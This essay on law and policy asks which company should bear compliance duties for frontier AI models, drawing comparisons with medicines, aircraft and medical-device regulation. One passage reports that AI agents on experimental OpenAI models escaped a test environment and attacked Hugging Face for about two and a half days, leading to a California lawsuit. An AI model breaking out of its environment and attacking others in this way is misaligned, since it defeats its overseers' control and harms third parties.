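# Who must comply: legal duties for frontier AI models and the case for a separate role of model provider

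## The companies behind a frontier model, and what it means to make one of them responsible

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Several governments now regulate these models directly, in addition to the products that companies build on them. Most of these laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Each law also needs a duty-holder, a person (in practice almost always a company) who is legally responsible for compliance and whom the regulator can penalise.

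Legislators have chosen the responsible person in different ways. The European Union's AI Act binds whoever places a model on the market under its own name, while California's law binds whoever trained it. Medicines law, which is much older, lets a company take legal responsibility for a drug that another company makes. Legislators could also create a separate legal role of *model provider* for the person who decides to make a model available to others and in whose name it is made available, whether or not that person trained it. The choice matters mainly when several companies share the work, because all of these rules make the same company responsible if it trains, owns, releases and runs its own model.

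### The acts that companies can split between them

Responsibility was easier to assign for older AI systems that performed a single task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes their production as tightly integrated, from the choice of data to the finished model, so that both the developer and the business using the system could foresee most of the harm it might do. With general-purpose models, intermediaries now adapt a model or build it into something else, and the roles have become harder to tell apart.

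At least seven acts can fall to different companies. Someone *trains* the model by running the computation that sets its parameters, the billions of numbers also called weights. Someone *owns* the rights in those weights, and someone *releases* the model, deciding that outsiders may have it and under what name. A *host* runs the model on its own computers and sells access. A *modifier* trains it further or alters it in another way. Someone builds the model into a product, and someone uses that product. The person who trained the model, or started its training, is its *developer*, and a person who uses an AI system in its own work or business is a *deployer*.

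Not everyone uses "deployer" this way. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use it for the company in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use, and call the business at the end of the chain the "user". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorted 1,901 AI incidents by the parties involved, had to set aside the "developer" and "deployer" labels in existing incident databases because the labels did not match the EU definitions.

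*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to map the relationships between about 9,700 organisations. Many hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, runs a research lab, supplies models to other companies and operates a chatbot. The map is densest around the 36 model companies where the search began, and it leaves out private deals, so it probably understates how finely companies divide the work.

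Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, is a good example of this division. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained the underlying model, Kimi K2.5, and published its weights. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidates on its own tests, trained it further on a large body of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Cursor released the result under its own name. It confirmed the model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi, and one of its vice-presidents then put the base model's share of the total computing power at about a quarter, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). A third company, Fireworks AI, hosted the platform on which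 Cursor worked with Kimi under a commercial agreement, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* presented a successor built on the same Kimi base, and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85 percent of the computing power went into Cursor's own training. Cursor announced at the same time that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so two companies may have "trained the model" next time. On 14 August 2026 Cursor's maker, Anysphere, became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. By December SpaceX had renamed the Cursor coding tool Grok Build, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. The renaming did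 not apply to the Composer model inside the tool.

Hosting can prevent a model's developer from seeing how the model is used. Amazon, for example, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team can enter, so the developer can't see the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. For certain models, however, customers must let Amazon keep usage data and share it with the developer. How much a developer can observe after release therefore depends partly on its terms with the host.

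### Model and system

A law must specify what its duties apply to as well as who bears them. The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accordingly describes a chain of model providers, system providers and deployers. Yet the boundary between a model and a system is unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but 43 of "AI model". Most official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD first treated a model as a representation of the outside world, but by 2024 its definition covered nearly anything that turns inputs into outputs.

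Their own proposal for present-day AI is a narrow definition, in which a model is a set of trained parameters together with the architecture, the exact specification of how a computer applies those parameters to an input. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside and whatever else the builder has connected. A component counts as part of the model if it is part of the system and consists of trained parameters. The weights meet this test, and so does an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a company trains and attaches to a model to specialise it. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any question from a user, does not meet the test, and neither does a database in which the system looks things up. Filters that block dangerous questions or answers may or may not meet it, since some are simple rules and others are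 small trained models.

Suppose two companies adapt the same model for medical work. One writes a long system prompt and connects a database of clinical guidelines, and the other trains an adapter. Doctors might notice little difference between the results, but on this definition only the second company has modified the model, so only it can fall under a duty that modification triggers. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, lists prompts and connected databases among the strategies a business can use to avoid the heavier obligations in the EU Act.

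Courts and regulators have also had to deal with the boundary between model and system. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that any such model can generate sexual text, but the court looked at their system prompts, safety settings and app design, which are all part of the system. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service, but part of its complaint concerned the model, because OpenAI had used personal data in training that may have left traces in the weights. OpenAI controlled both the service and the model. If they had belonged to two companies, the order could have applied to one that could not change the model.

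Sun and colleagues leave open the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. They also acknowledge that companies sell models bundled with other components. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, covers safety filters that, on their definition, lie outside the model. They answer that a seller whose bundle contains a model still owes the duties for that model. This seems right, and it leaves room for a law on models to require safeguards in the surrounding system. The location of a safeguard still matters in practice. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some risks, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, are better handled once in the model than by overlapping safeguards in every product built on it. Also, someone who obtains a copy of the weights does not get the filters that sit outside them.

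### Duties before a harm and liability after it

"Responsible" can mean two things in law. A compliance duty is something a company owes to a regulator whether or not anybody gets hurt, and the regulator can penalise a breach that harmed no one. For frontier models the usual duties are:

- to write, and often to publish, a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the company looks for, how it measures them and what it does when it finds them;
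- to test the model, including by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour;
- to document the training, abilities and limits of the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it;
- to report serious incidents;
- to secure the weights, because a thief with a copy can run the model without the original company's safeguards.

Hacker and colleagues list red teaming, incident reporting and cybersecurity among the EU's requirements for the most powerful models. These tasks require different kinds of access. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes that each task go to whoever has the information and capability to do it. Developers would run tests that require direct access to the training data or the model, and companies further down the supply chain would report incidents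 and vulnerabilities back up it. Suppliers that cannot see their host's logs, such as those on Bedrock, depend on these reports. Cybersecurity is harder to assign to a single company because the host also needs a copy of the weights.

Liability, by contrast, is owed to someone who has suffered harm, and a court usually decides on it afterwards. An incident report also comes after the event, but it is a compliance duty because the company owes it to the authority even if no victim sues. Several companies in a chain can be liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to manufacturers of defective software and components. An injured person may have a claim against the maker of a component as well as the maker of the finished product.

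The state can also act after a harm, under laws that predate frontier models. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes statutes on unfair competition and nuisance, and alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was entirely foreseeable. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

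In the suit, the attorney general could name both OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with up to a hundred unnamed others, and leave the court to decide who is responsible for what. A compliance duty must identify the responsible company in advance. If the law is vague about which company must test a model before release, each may assume that another has done it. It also matters when the duty begins, because a duty that begins only at release would not have covered the models in the July attack, which were experimental versions in OpenAI's own research environment.

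Reed and colleagues doubt that any one company can be responsible for everything. Developers don't know how others will use a model, users don't know its weaknesses, and nobody sees the entire chain. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and give its suppliers duties in proportion to their knowledge and control. Their paper is mainly about businesses such as banks and online platforms that hand regulated work to AI agents. For frontier models, theirs is a serious objection to making one company alone report incidents, which occur wherever people use the model. It is a weaker objection to making one company responsible for testing before release, when the people who trained the model still have most of the relevant knowledge.

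### One chain of companies

A fixed set of facts makes it easier to compare legal regimes, because one can ask of each whom it would bind. Suppose the following:

- Company A trains a model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP.
- Its parent company, B, owns the model and releases it under B's name.
- Cloud company C hosts it.
- Company D trains it further with 4×10²⁵ FLOP.
- Hospital E uses D's version.

A and B belong to one corporate group but are separate persons in law, so a rule for whoever trains the model and a rule for whoever releases it would apply to different companies. D's training adds only about 13 percent to the computing power that A used, whereas Cursor says it supplied about three quarters of the total for Composer 2. But even a small amount of further training can change how a model behaves, and D may know little about the data that A used. C holds a copy of the weights and may be able to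 see how customers use the model. E sees what happens to its patients. If E only writes a system prompt, it changes the system but not the model that D supplied.

If a wrong recommendation harms a patient, the patient might sue E, D and perhaps A, and a court could divide the loss among them. But a regulator cannot use the prospect of such a lawsuit to work out, months earlier, whose safety framework to ask for or who should have tested the model.

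Two variants make the case harder. In the first, A is abroad and publishes the weights. C, D and anyone else can then download and run this open-weight model without a contract, and nobody can recall the copies. The only companies within a regulator's reach may be ones that had no part in the original training. In the second, B sells all rights in the model to company F after the release. F then owns a model it neither trained nor released, while the people and records needed to explain the model may still be at A. The law then has to specify whether the duties pass to F with the rights, stay where they were, or lapse.

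## Medicines: the trial sponsor and the holder of the marketing authorisation

Drug companies divided up the work on a product long before AI companies did. Suppose a university chemist discovers a promising molecule, and the university licenses it to a small biotech company. The biotech company hires one contractor to run the clinical trials and another to make the tablets. After regulators approve the drug, a large pharmaceutical company buys it. When the patents expire, other manufacturers sell generic copies with the same active ingredient.

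At each of these stages, medicines law in the United States and the European Union makes someone answerable to the regulator. A university is never answerable merely because it made the discovery, and the answerable party need not be the company that makes the tablets.

### Starting a trial

In the US, the biotech company must file an application with the medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before it tests an unapproved drug on people. This makes it the trial's *sponsor*. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines a sponsor as a person who "takes responsibility for and initiates a clinical investigation". The sponsor can be a company, a university, a public agency or an individual. In everyday speech a sponsor is someone who pays, but the University of North Carolina (UNC) notes in its glossary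 of research terms that the word has a different meaning in FDA rules.

Under this definition, the FDA doesn't have to work out who contributed most to a drug. No trial can lawfully begin until somebody has signed the application and so accepted the duties that come with it. If the signer has no US address, someone who does must countersign.

The sponsor usually doesn't treat patients. It chooses qualified doctors, called investigators, gives them the information they need, monitors their work and promptly tells them and the FDA about significant new risks. If it concludes that the drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the trials concerned within five working days and notify every investigator who has ever taken part. It can stop the trials because it controls the supply of the drug. It may ship the drug only to participating investigators, must record each shipment,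 and must stop supplying any investigator who breaks the rules and won't correct the problem.

The first planned use of a drug in people triggers these duties. This comes after discovery but well before the drug goes on sale, so the duties cover even a dangerous product that never reaches the market. The sponsor may not sell the drug commercially during the trials. A drug intended only for laboratory tests or research animals is exempt from the trial rules if its supplier follows certain shipping requirements.

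### Contractors and co-sponsors

The contractor that runs the trials is a *contract research organisation*, an independent company that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations. It may design the study, monitor the hospitals or evaluate reports of side effects. US law lets the sponsor transfer any or all of its obligations in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some of them, the document must describe each one, and any obligation it does not describe stays with the sponsor. If the sponsor transfers all of them, a general statement is enough. The sponsor's trial application to the FDA must also include the contractor's name and address and a list of the obligations transferred.

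Suppose the biotech company's contract covers the monitoring of hospitals but doesn't mention who evaluates reports of side effects. The biotech company still has that duty, so the FDA knows whom to penalise if nobody does it. But if each company believes the other is reading the reports, a dangerous pattern may go unnoticed. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011), Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an acting associate director at the FDA, listed unclear transfers of duties among the sources of trouble, along with sponsors that did little to oversee their contractors during the work.

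The American rule lets a sponsor transfer an obligation to a contractor, rather than only delegate the work. The contractor must then comply with the regulations for that obligation, and if it doesn't, the FDA can take the same action against it as against a sponsor. The regulation doesn't expressly keep the sponsor responsible for obligations it has transferred, but international guidelines on clinical trials, which the FDA has adopted as guidance, leave the sponsor ultimately responsible for the quality and integrity of the data.

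EU law is clearer on this point. Under the Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014), the sponsor takes responsibility for initiating and managing the trial and for setting up its financing. It may delegate any or all of its tasks by written contract, but this does not reduce its responsibility, particularly for the safety of the participants and the reliability of the data.

The EU regulation also allows several sponsors for one trial. Each has all of a sponsor's responsibilities unless they divide these up in a written contract, and any responsibility the contract doesn't assign belongs to all of them. Because the authorities need to deal with a single sponsor on some matters, the co-sponsors must choose one to handle the authorisation procedure, one to answer questions from participants, investigators and governments, and one to carry out any corrective measures that a government orders. The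 same sponsor can do all three.

A sponsor based outside the Union normally needs a legal representative in the Union, who is responsible for ensuring that the sponsor meets its legal duties. A member state may accept a contact person instead if the trial takes place in no other member state.

BioNTech, the German company that developed the BioNTech-Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine, sponsored its main trial, but Pfizer was responsible for the trial's design and conduct. A BioNTech subsidiary later obtained the marketing authorisation in the EU. If the two companies had swapped these roles, the vaccine would have been the same, but the regulators would have dealt with a different duty-holder.

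### Selling the drug in the US

After the trials, the biotech company applies to the FDA for approval to sell the drug. US regulations call the company the *applicant*, even after approval. It is then in the role of an authorisation holder, the person that a regulator has allowed to market a product and that is responsible for it while it is sold.

Much of this work consists of collecting reports of harm. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the applicant to promptly review such reports from any source, including its own studies, foreign sales and the scientific literature. If an event is serious and unexpected, the applicant must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days of receiving the information. It must report most other events every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

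Two of the definitions are broad. An adverse drug experience is any adverse event associated with the use of the drug, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, so overdoses, abuse and failures to work all count. An event is unexpected if the current label doesn't list it, even if the drug's chemistry made it likely. It is also unexpected if it is more severe than what the label lists, such as the death of liver tissue when the label mentions only hepatitis. These definitions leave the applicant little room to avoid reporting an event by arguing that its drug was not at fault. However, a report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm.

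Any manufacturer, packer or distributor named on the label must also make the 15-day reports. To avoid duplicates, such a company can instead send reports of serious events to the applicant within five days and keep a record of this. The tablet maker in the example has this duty only if its name is on the label. FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting* also lists companies with approved generics among those that must report.

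This partly answers the objection of Reed and colleagues that no company sees the whole chain. An applicant doesn't need to see every patient, because its duty to report begins when it receives information, and the other companies named on the label have to pass on what they know. The system still misses a great deal. American doctors and hospitals have no general duty to report the side effects of ordinary drugs, so the applicant may never hear of a particular case.

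If the applicant fails to keep the required records or make the required reports, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval, after which it can no longer be sold. Withdrawal is drastic when patients depend on the drug, but a company with only one product has good reason to take even a remote threat of it seriously.

### A change of owner

The large pharmaceutical company now buys the drug. FindLaw's *Change in ownership of an application*, which reproduces the federal rule, sets out a simple procedure. The old owner tells the FDA in writing that it has transferred all rights in the application. The new owner submits a signed application form, states the date the change takes effect, and commits to the agreements, promises and conditions that the old owner made. It must also confirm that it has a complete copy of the approved application and the associated records, or ask the FDA for a copy.

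The FDA does not have to approve the buyer of a marketing authorisation, but it knows the date from which the buyer is responsible. The buyer must keep the seller's promises to the FDA, such as a promise to carry out a further safety study. The buyer can change the drug's brand name on the label and wait until the next annual report to tell the FDA.

EU law is stricter about medicines with a Union-wide authorisation. A 1996 regulation requires an application to transfer the authorisation, with evidence that the buyer has the complete file and can carry out a holder's responsibilities. The transfer takes effect only after the European Commission has amended its decision.

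Either procedure would settle some of what was unclear in the earlier example of a company, F, that buys a frontier model it neither trained nor released. F would become responsible on a known date and would have to obtain the records. However, the US rule guarantees the buyer documents but not expertise, because the scientists who understand a drug may stay with the seller, just as the engineers who trained a model might. Only the European procedure examines whether the buyer can carry out its duties.

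### The EU authorisation holder

The EU is replacing its main medicines laws, but the old ones still apply. Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026, and the new Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 enter into force on 23 December, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Most provisions apply only from December 2028. Until then, Directive 2001/83 governs authorisations by individual member states, and Regulation 726/2004 governs those the Commission grants for the entire Union.

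Both require the authorisation holder to be established in the Union. An American biotech company therefore can't hold an EU authorisation directly and needs a European subsidiary or another European company to apply. The FDA, however, accepts foreign applicants as long as someone with an American address countersigns.

The holder is responsible for marketing the medicine, and under the directive it remains legally responsible even if it designates a representative in a country. Regulation 726/2004 has a similar rule for holders that place a medicine on the market through others. A local distributor might deal with the health ministry and answer doctors' questions, but it doesn't replace the holder. This differs from the EU AI Act, which lets a provider outside the Union appoint an authorised representative inside it.

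A requirement of establishment is weak if the European subsidiary is small and does as its parent tells it. EU law deals with this in part through fines. For certain breaches involving centrally authorised medicines, the Commission can fine the holder up to 5 percent of its turnover in the Union. The holder remains the named duty-holder, but since 2019 Regulation 726/2004 has also provided for penalties on its parent and other companies in the same group if they had a decisive influence over the holder, were involved in the breach, or could have addressed it.

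EU law also requires companies to name individuals. The authorisation holder must have a *qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of a medicine's safety in use, permanently at its disposal. This person must live and work in the Union, and sets up and maintains the holder's monitoring system. The authorities can therefore call a specific person about a safety problem, and that person needs to know how the company collects and assesses its safety reports.

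A different *qualified person* decides whether each batch of a medicine can leave the factory. He or she normally needs a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and practical experience in drug manufacturing. This person works for the holder of the manufacturing authorisation, a separate permit for companies that make or import medicines. In the example, the holder is the contractor that makes the tablets. Before a batch is released, the qualified person must certify in a register that the manufacturer made and checked it according to the law and the terms of the marketing authorisation. A qualified person who neglects these duties can face disciplinary proceedings and temporary suspension.

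The tablet maker therefore has serious duties even though another company holds the marketing authorisation. A professional must sign for each batch, and signing carelessly can have consequences for that person beyond the employer's disapproval. But the manufacturer pays the professional's salary, so he or she is not an independent inspector. Neither qualified person takes over the authorisation holder's responsibility.

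The reform keeps the role of authorisation holder and adds to its duties. The law firm GA_P (2026) describes a new power for member states to request that a holder place an authorised medicine on their markets and supply enough for their patients. At present, the main sanction for not selling a medicine is losing the authorisation. Abreu Advogados' *New Rules on the Validity of Marketing Authorisations for Medicinal Products* (2026) explains that, under the current Article 24, an authorisation can lapse if the medicine isn't on the market within three years.

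D Young & Co, a firm of patent attorneys, adds that a holder withdrawing a product from sale will have to give twelve months' notice and make sure that children can still get it, for instance by transferring the authorisation to another manufacturer. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reports that some measures against shortages, including compulsory prevention plans for prescription medicines, apply as early as 23 December. Once regulators can rely on one party to carry out safety duties, they are evidently tempted to give it other duties too.

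### Three lawsuits over warnings

The duties described so far are owed to a regulator, but patients can also sue. In the US they usually sue under state law, often claiming that the drug's label did not adequately warn of a danger. But federal law determines what the label may contain, and it overrides state law where a company cannot comply with both, which lawyers call pre-emption. The company being sued, the company that controls the label and the company that sold the drug may be different, and three cases show how much this matters.

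In *Wyeth v. Levine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009, the trial sponsor and the holder of the marketing authorisation were the same company. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine and received Phenergan, Wyeth's drug against nausea. A clinician tried to inject it directly into a vein, but some of the drug reached an artery. Gangrene set in, and doctors had to amputate her hand and then her forearm. The label warned about gangrene but didn't instruct clinicians to use a drip, which was safer. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for her earlier settlement with the clinic and the clinician.

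Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label that the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. An FDA regulation allowed a manufacturer to strengthen a warning as soon as it applied for approval of the change, and Wyeth had not shown that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that "the manufacturer bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". He added that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA, which has limited resources to monitor the thousands on the market. Justice Alito objected in dissent that juries would now second-guess the FDA, even though they see the injured patient and not the patients whom the drug helped.

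*PLIVA v. Mensing*, two years later, concerned the makers of generics. Doctors prescribed Reglan, a drug for digestive problems, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, and pharmacists gave them the generic version, metoclopramide. After taking it for several years, both women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible disorder that causes involuntary movements. They argued that the makers should have warned more clearly about long-term use.

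The Supreme Court rejected their claims by five votes to four. Federal law requires a generic to have the same label as the brand-name drug. The FDA told the Court that generic makers therefore could not use the procedure open to Wyeth or send doctors letters with new warnings. They could have asked the FDA to change the label for everybody, but Justice Thomas held for the majority that this was not enough, because state law required a safer label and the generic makers could not lawfully produce one by themselves.

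Thomas conceded that the outcome would make little sense to the two women, who could have sued if their pharmacists had given them Reglan. Justice Sotomayor stressed the same point in her dissent, and noted that generics already accounted for three quarters of American prescriptions. In 2013 the FDA proposed to let generic makers strengthen their own warnings, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

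The ruling exposes a defect in the arrangement. A generic maker has its own approval, profits from the sales and must report side effects, yet it cannot change the warning in response to what it learns. This might be tolerable for the regulator, since the FDA can order a change to all the labels at once, but it can leave an injured patient with nobody to sue.

The Supreme Court of California addressed that gap in *T.H. v. Novartis* in 2017. Novartis made Brethine, a brand-name asthma drug containing terbutaline, until it sold its rights to aaiPharma in 2001. Doctors also used terbutaline to delay premature labour, a use the FDA had not approved. In 2007 a woman pregnant with twins received generic terbutaline for this purpose, and doctors later diagnosed both children with autism. The twins sued Novartis, alleging that it had known or should have known about the danger to unborn children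 and had failed to warn of it on the label while it still owned Brethine.

Novartis had not made the drug that the mother took, and it had not owned the brand for the previous six years. The court still let the case proceed. It held unanimously that a brand-name manufacturer owes a duty of care to people who take the generic, because the manufacturer controls the warning that generic makers must copy. The manufacturer can foresee that if its label omits a danger, the generic label will omit it too.

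By four votes to three, the court also held that selling the drug had not ended Novartis's potential liability. The alleged negligence took place before the sale, and it was foreseeable that the buyer, aaiPharma, would keep the deficient label. The court did not require Novartis to update a label it no longer controlled. The three dissenting judges thought that Novartis's responsibility should have ended when it gave up control of the label, since aaiPharma had had years to add a warning. The ruling concerned only whether the twins had a valid legal claim, not whether terbutaline had harmed them or whether Novartis had been negligent.

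Most other American courts have refused to hold brand-name companies liable for generics they did not make, so the California ruling is weak evidence of how a court elsewhere would decide. But its distinction between past conduct and present duties seems sound. When the biotech company sells its drug, the buyer takes over the reporting and the label, but the seller may still be liable for a warning it should have added before the sale.

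### What makes the role work

In medicines law, one company puts its name on an application, and the regulator can hold it to the main duties from then on. The regulator therefore doesn't have to decide who "really" made a drug, or reconstruct the supply chain, before it knows which company to contact. Investigators, manufacturers and distributors still have narrower duties of their own, and the main duty-holder depends on them for information.

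A company becomes the authorisation holder because it can't lawfully sell the drug otherwise, and it can lose the right to sell if it neglects its duties. The EU and California laws on frontier models require no approval before release, so an AI law could create a similar role without giving companies the main reason that authorisation holders take their duties seriously. It would have to rely on fines or court orders, or adopt one of the proposals for drug-style approval of AI.

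Delegation works best under the European rule, which lets a sponsor hand over tasks but keeps it responsible for the result. The American rule on trial contractors, however, lets the FDA act directly against a contractor that does its work badly. A legislator could combine the two by making the contractor answerable for its own tasks and the sponsor for all of them. Under any of these arrangements, the law has to specify who is responsible for any task the contract omits.

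A formal transfer matters for a similar reason. Without one, a seller could claim that its duties had passed to the buyer, and the buyer could deny accepting them. The medicines rules avoid this by requiring documents from both sides and an effective date.

None of this is much use if the responsible company lacks power over the product. A trial sponsor can stop shipments, and a brand-name manufacturer can strengthen its warnings, but a generic maker must wait for someone else to change the label. A company that put its name on a frontier model without any right to retrain it, restrict access to it or see its training records would be in much the same position as the generic makers in *PLIVA*. If the weights were already public, even a company with all those rights could not withdraw the model the way a sponsor withdraws a drug, by stopping supply and taking back unused stock.

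## Aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants: three other ways to assign responsibility

Medicines law gives one company the main duties for each drug. Aircraft law divides the main duties among the companies that design, build and fly an aircraft. EU medical device law places them on the company that sells a device under its own name, and nuclear law places them on the company that runs the power plant.

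### Aircraft: separate approvals for design, production and use

Suppose one engineering company designs a small airliner, another builds it and an airline buys one. eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* sets out three approvals that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must give before the plane can carry passengers.

A *type certificate* approves the design. The applicant submits drawings, calculations and test reports and carries out test flights, which must total at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. Any interested person may apply, so the holder need not be the designer, but the applicant must show the FAA that the design meets the safety rules. A *production certificate* lets the type certificate holder, or a company it licenses, build copies of the design. The builder must ensure that every finished aircraft matches the approved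 design and is safe to fly. An *airworthiness certificate* covers a single aircraft and goes with it to the next owner.

Once an aircraft is in service, its owner or operator is primarily responsible for keeping it airworthy, according to eCFR's *§ 91.403 General*.

This division matches the ways an aircraft can become unsafe. A design flaw affects every copy, a manufacturing fault may affect only a few, and poor maintenance affects only the aircraft concerned. But the companies need information from one another, and EU law regulates how they share it. If different companies design and build an aircraft, the builder must have a documented arrangement with the designer. The template agreement published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, makes the designer responsible for sending the builder correct and current design data. The two companies are jointly responsible for dealing with any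 aircraft that departs from the design.

### What the design holder owes after the sale

The holder of a type certificate has duties for as long as it keeps the certificate. In the US, it must report fires, engine failures, brake failures and certain other problems to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. It doesn't have to report a failure caused by bad maintenance or one that someone else has already reported.

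The American duty covers products that the certificate holder made itself, and a company that builds under licence has the same duty for its own products. The EU duty is broader. Under the rules reproduced by EASA, the design holder must report any potentially unsafe condition it knows of in an aircraft covered by its certificate, whoever built the aircraft. It must do so within 72 hours of identifying the condition. It must also collect and analyse reports of problems and tell the operators it knows of how to submit them. A builder that has released an aircraft and later finds that the aircraft may not match the design must tell the design holder.

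A report is of little use unless someone can correct the problem. When an aircraft type turns out to be unsafe, the FAA can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to fix it. If the fix requires a design change, the FAA can require the type certificate holder to submit the change for approval and then give the details to every operator. Each operator must make sure the work is done on its own aircraft. No single company could do all of this, because the operators have the aircraft but need the certificate holder's design data to change them.

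An American holder may sell its type certificate after notifying the FAA in writing of the buyer's name and address and the expected date of the transfer. It can sell to a foreign company only if the US has a suitable agreement with that company's country. The transfer rule does not require the FAA to check whether the buyer is competent. But a production certificate is not transferable, so a buyer that wants to build the aircraft must apply for its own, and the FAA then examines the buyer's quality system. EU law is stricter, as it is with medicines. According to EASA, a holder may transfer a type certificate only to a person who has demonstrated the ability to carry out the holder's duties, normally by obtaining approval as a design organisation.

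### Changing somebody else's aircraft

Airlines keep aircraft for decades, and other companies alter them, for instance by turning passenger airliners into freighters. Under US law, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and major otherwise. Minor changes need only a simple approval. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the entire aircraft again, the company needs a new type certificate.

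A company that makes a major change short of this to somebody else's design must apply for a *supplemental type certificate*. According to eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, this consists of the original type certificate and the FAA's approval of the change. The company must show that the change and every area of the aircraft it affects comply with the rules. The company then becomes a design holder in its own right. FAA's *Continued Operational Safety* includes holders of supplemental certificates among those who must report failures and supply maintenance instructions. Anyone else who wants to use the certificate to alter an aircraft needs the holder's written permission.

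The original designer remains responsible for the original design, but not for the modifier's work, which it may never have seen. The modifier doesn't have to take responsibility for the whole aircraft.

In the EU, the modifier must also prove that it is competent. EASA says, for example, that a company that converts a large airliner to carry freight, or installs an autopilot in one, should have full approval as a design organisation, but a company that rearranges the cabin may be able to follow a simpler procedure. The modifier must also declare whether it is relying on the original designer's data. If it is, the designer must confirm that it has no technical objection and agree to help keep the altered aircraft safe. A modifier without access to this data must prepare the evidence itself. A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further is in a similar position, but nobody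 has asked it for comparable evidence.

An accident cannot always be traced clearly to either the original design or a later change. In 1998 Swissair Flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia after a fire on board, killing all 229 people. A company other than the manufacturer held the supplemental type certificate for the aircraft's entertainment system. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found signs of electrical arcing on one of the system's cables, near where the fire probably began, but could not establish that this arc had started the fire. The fire then spread through flammable insulation that was part of the original design. The FAA later prohibited the entertainment system because of how it drew power. The disaster may have required both the modifier's wiring and the manufacturer's insulation.

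The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) tightened the rules for changes to existing designs because companies were producing fewer new designs and making more changes to old ones. The FAA now has to consider each change together with relevant earlier ones. If a change is significant, the affected areas must generally meet current safety standards rather than those that applied to the original aircraft. A change always counts as significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

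The rule has not always worked. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 by amending a type certificate that dated from the 1960s. New flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing was clearly responsible for the design, because it had modified its own aircraft. But the FAA had not properly understood how the new software would interact with the rest of the aircraft and its pilots. Any approval system that concentrates on what has changed carries this risk.

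### Medical devices: whoever sells the device under its own name

A company that pays a factory to design and make a heart monitor, then sells it under its own brand, is the monitor's *manufacturer* in EU law. The definition, in Article 2(30) of the EU's main law on medical devices (*Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2019), covers a person who markets a device under their own name or trade mark and either makes or fully refurbishes it or has someone else design, make or refurbish it. The factory would be the manufacturer only if it also sold the monitor under its own name.

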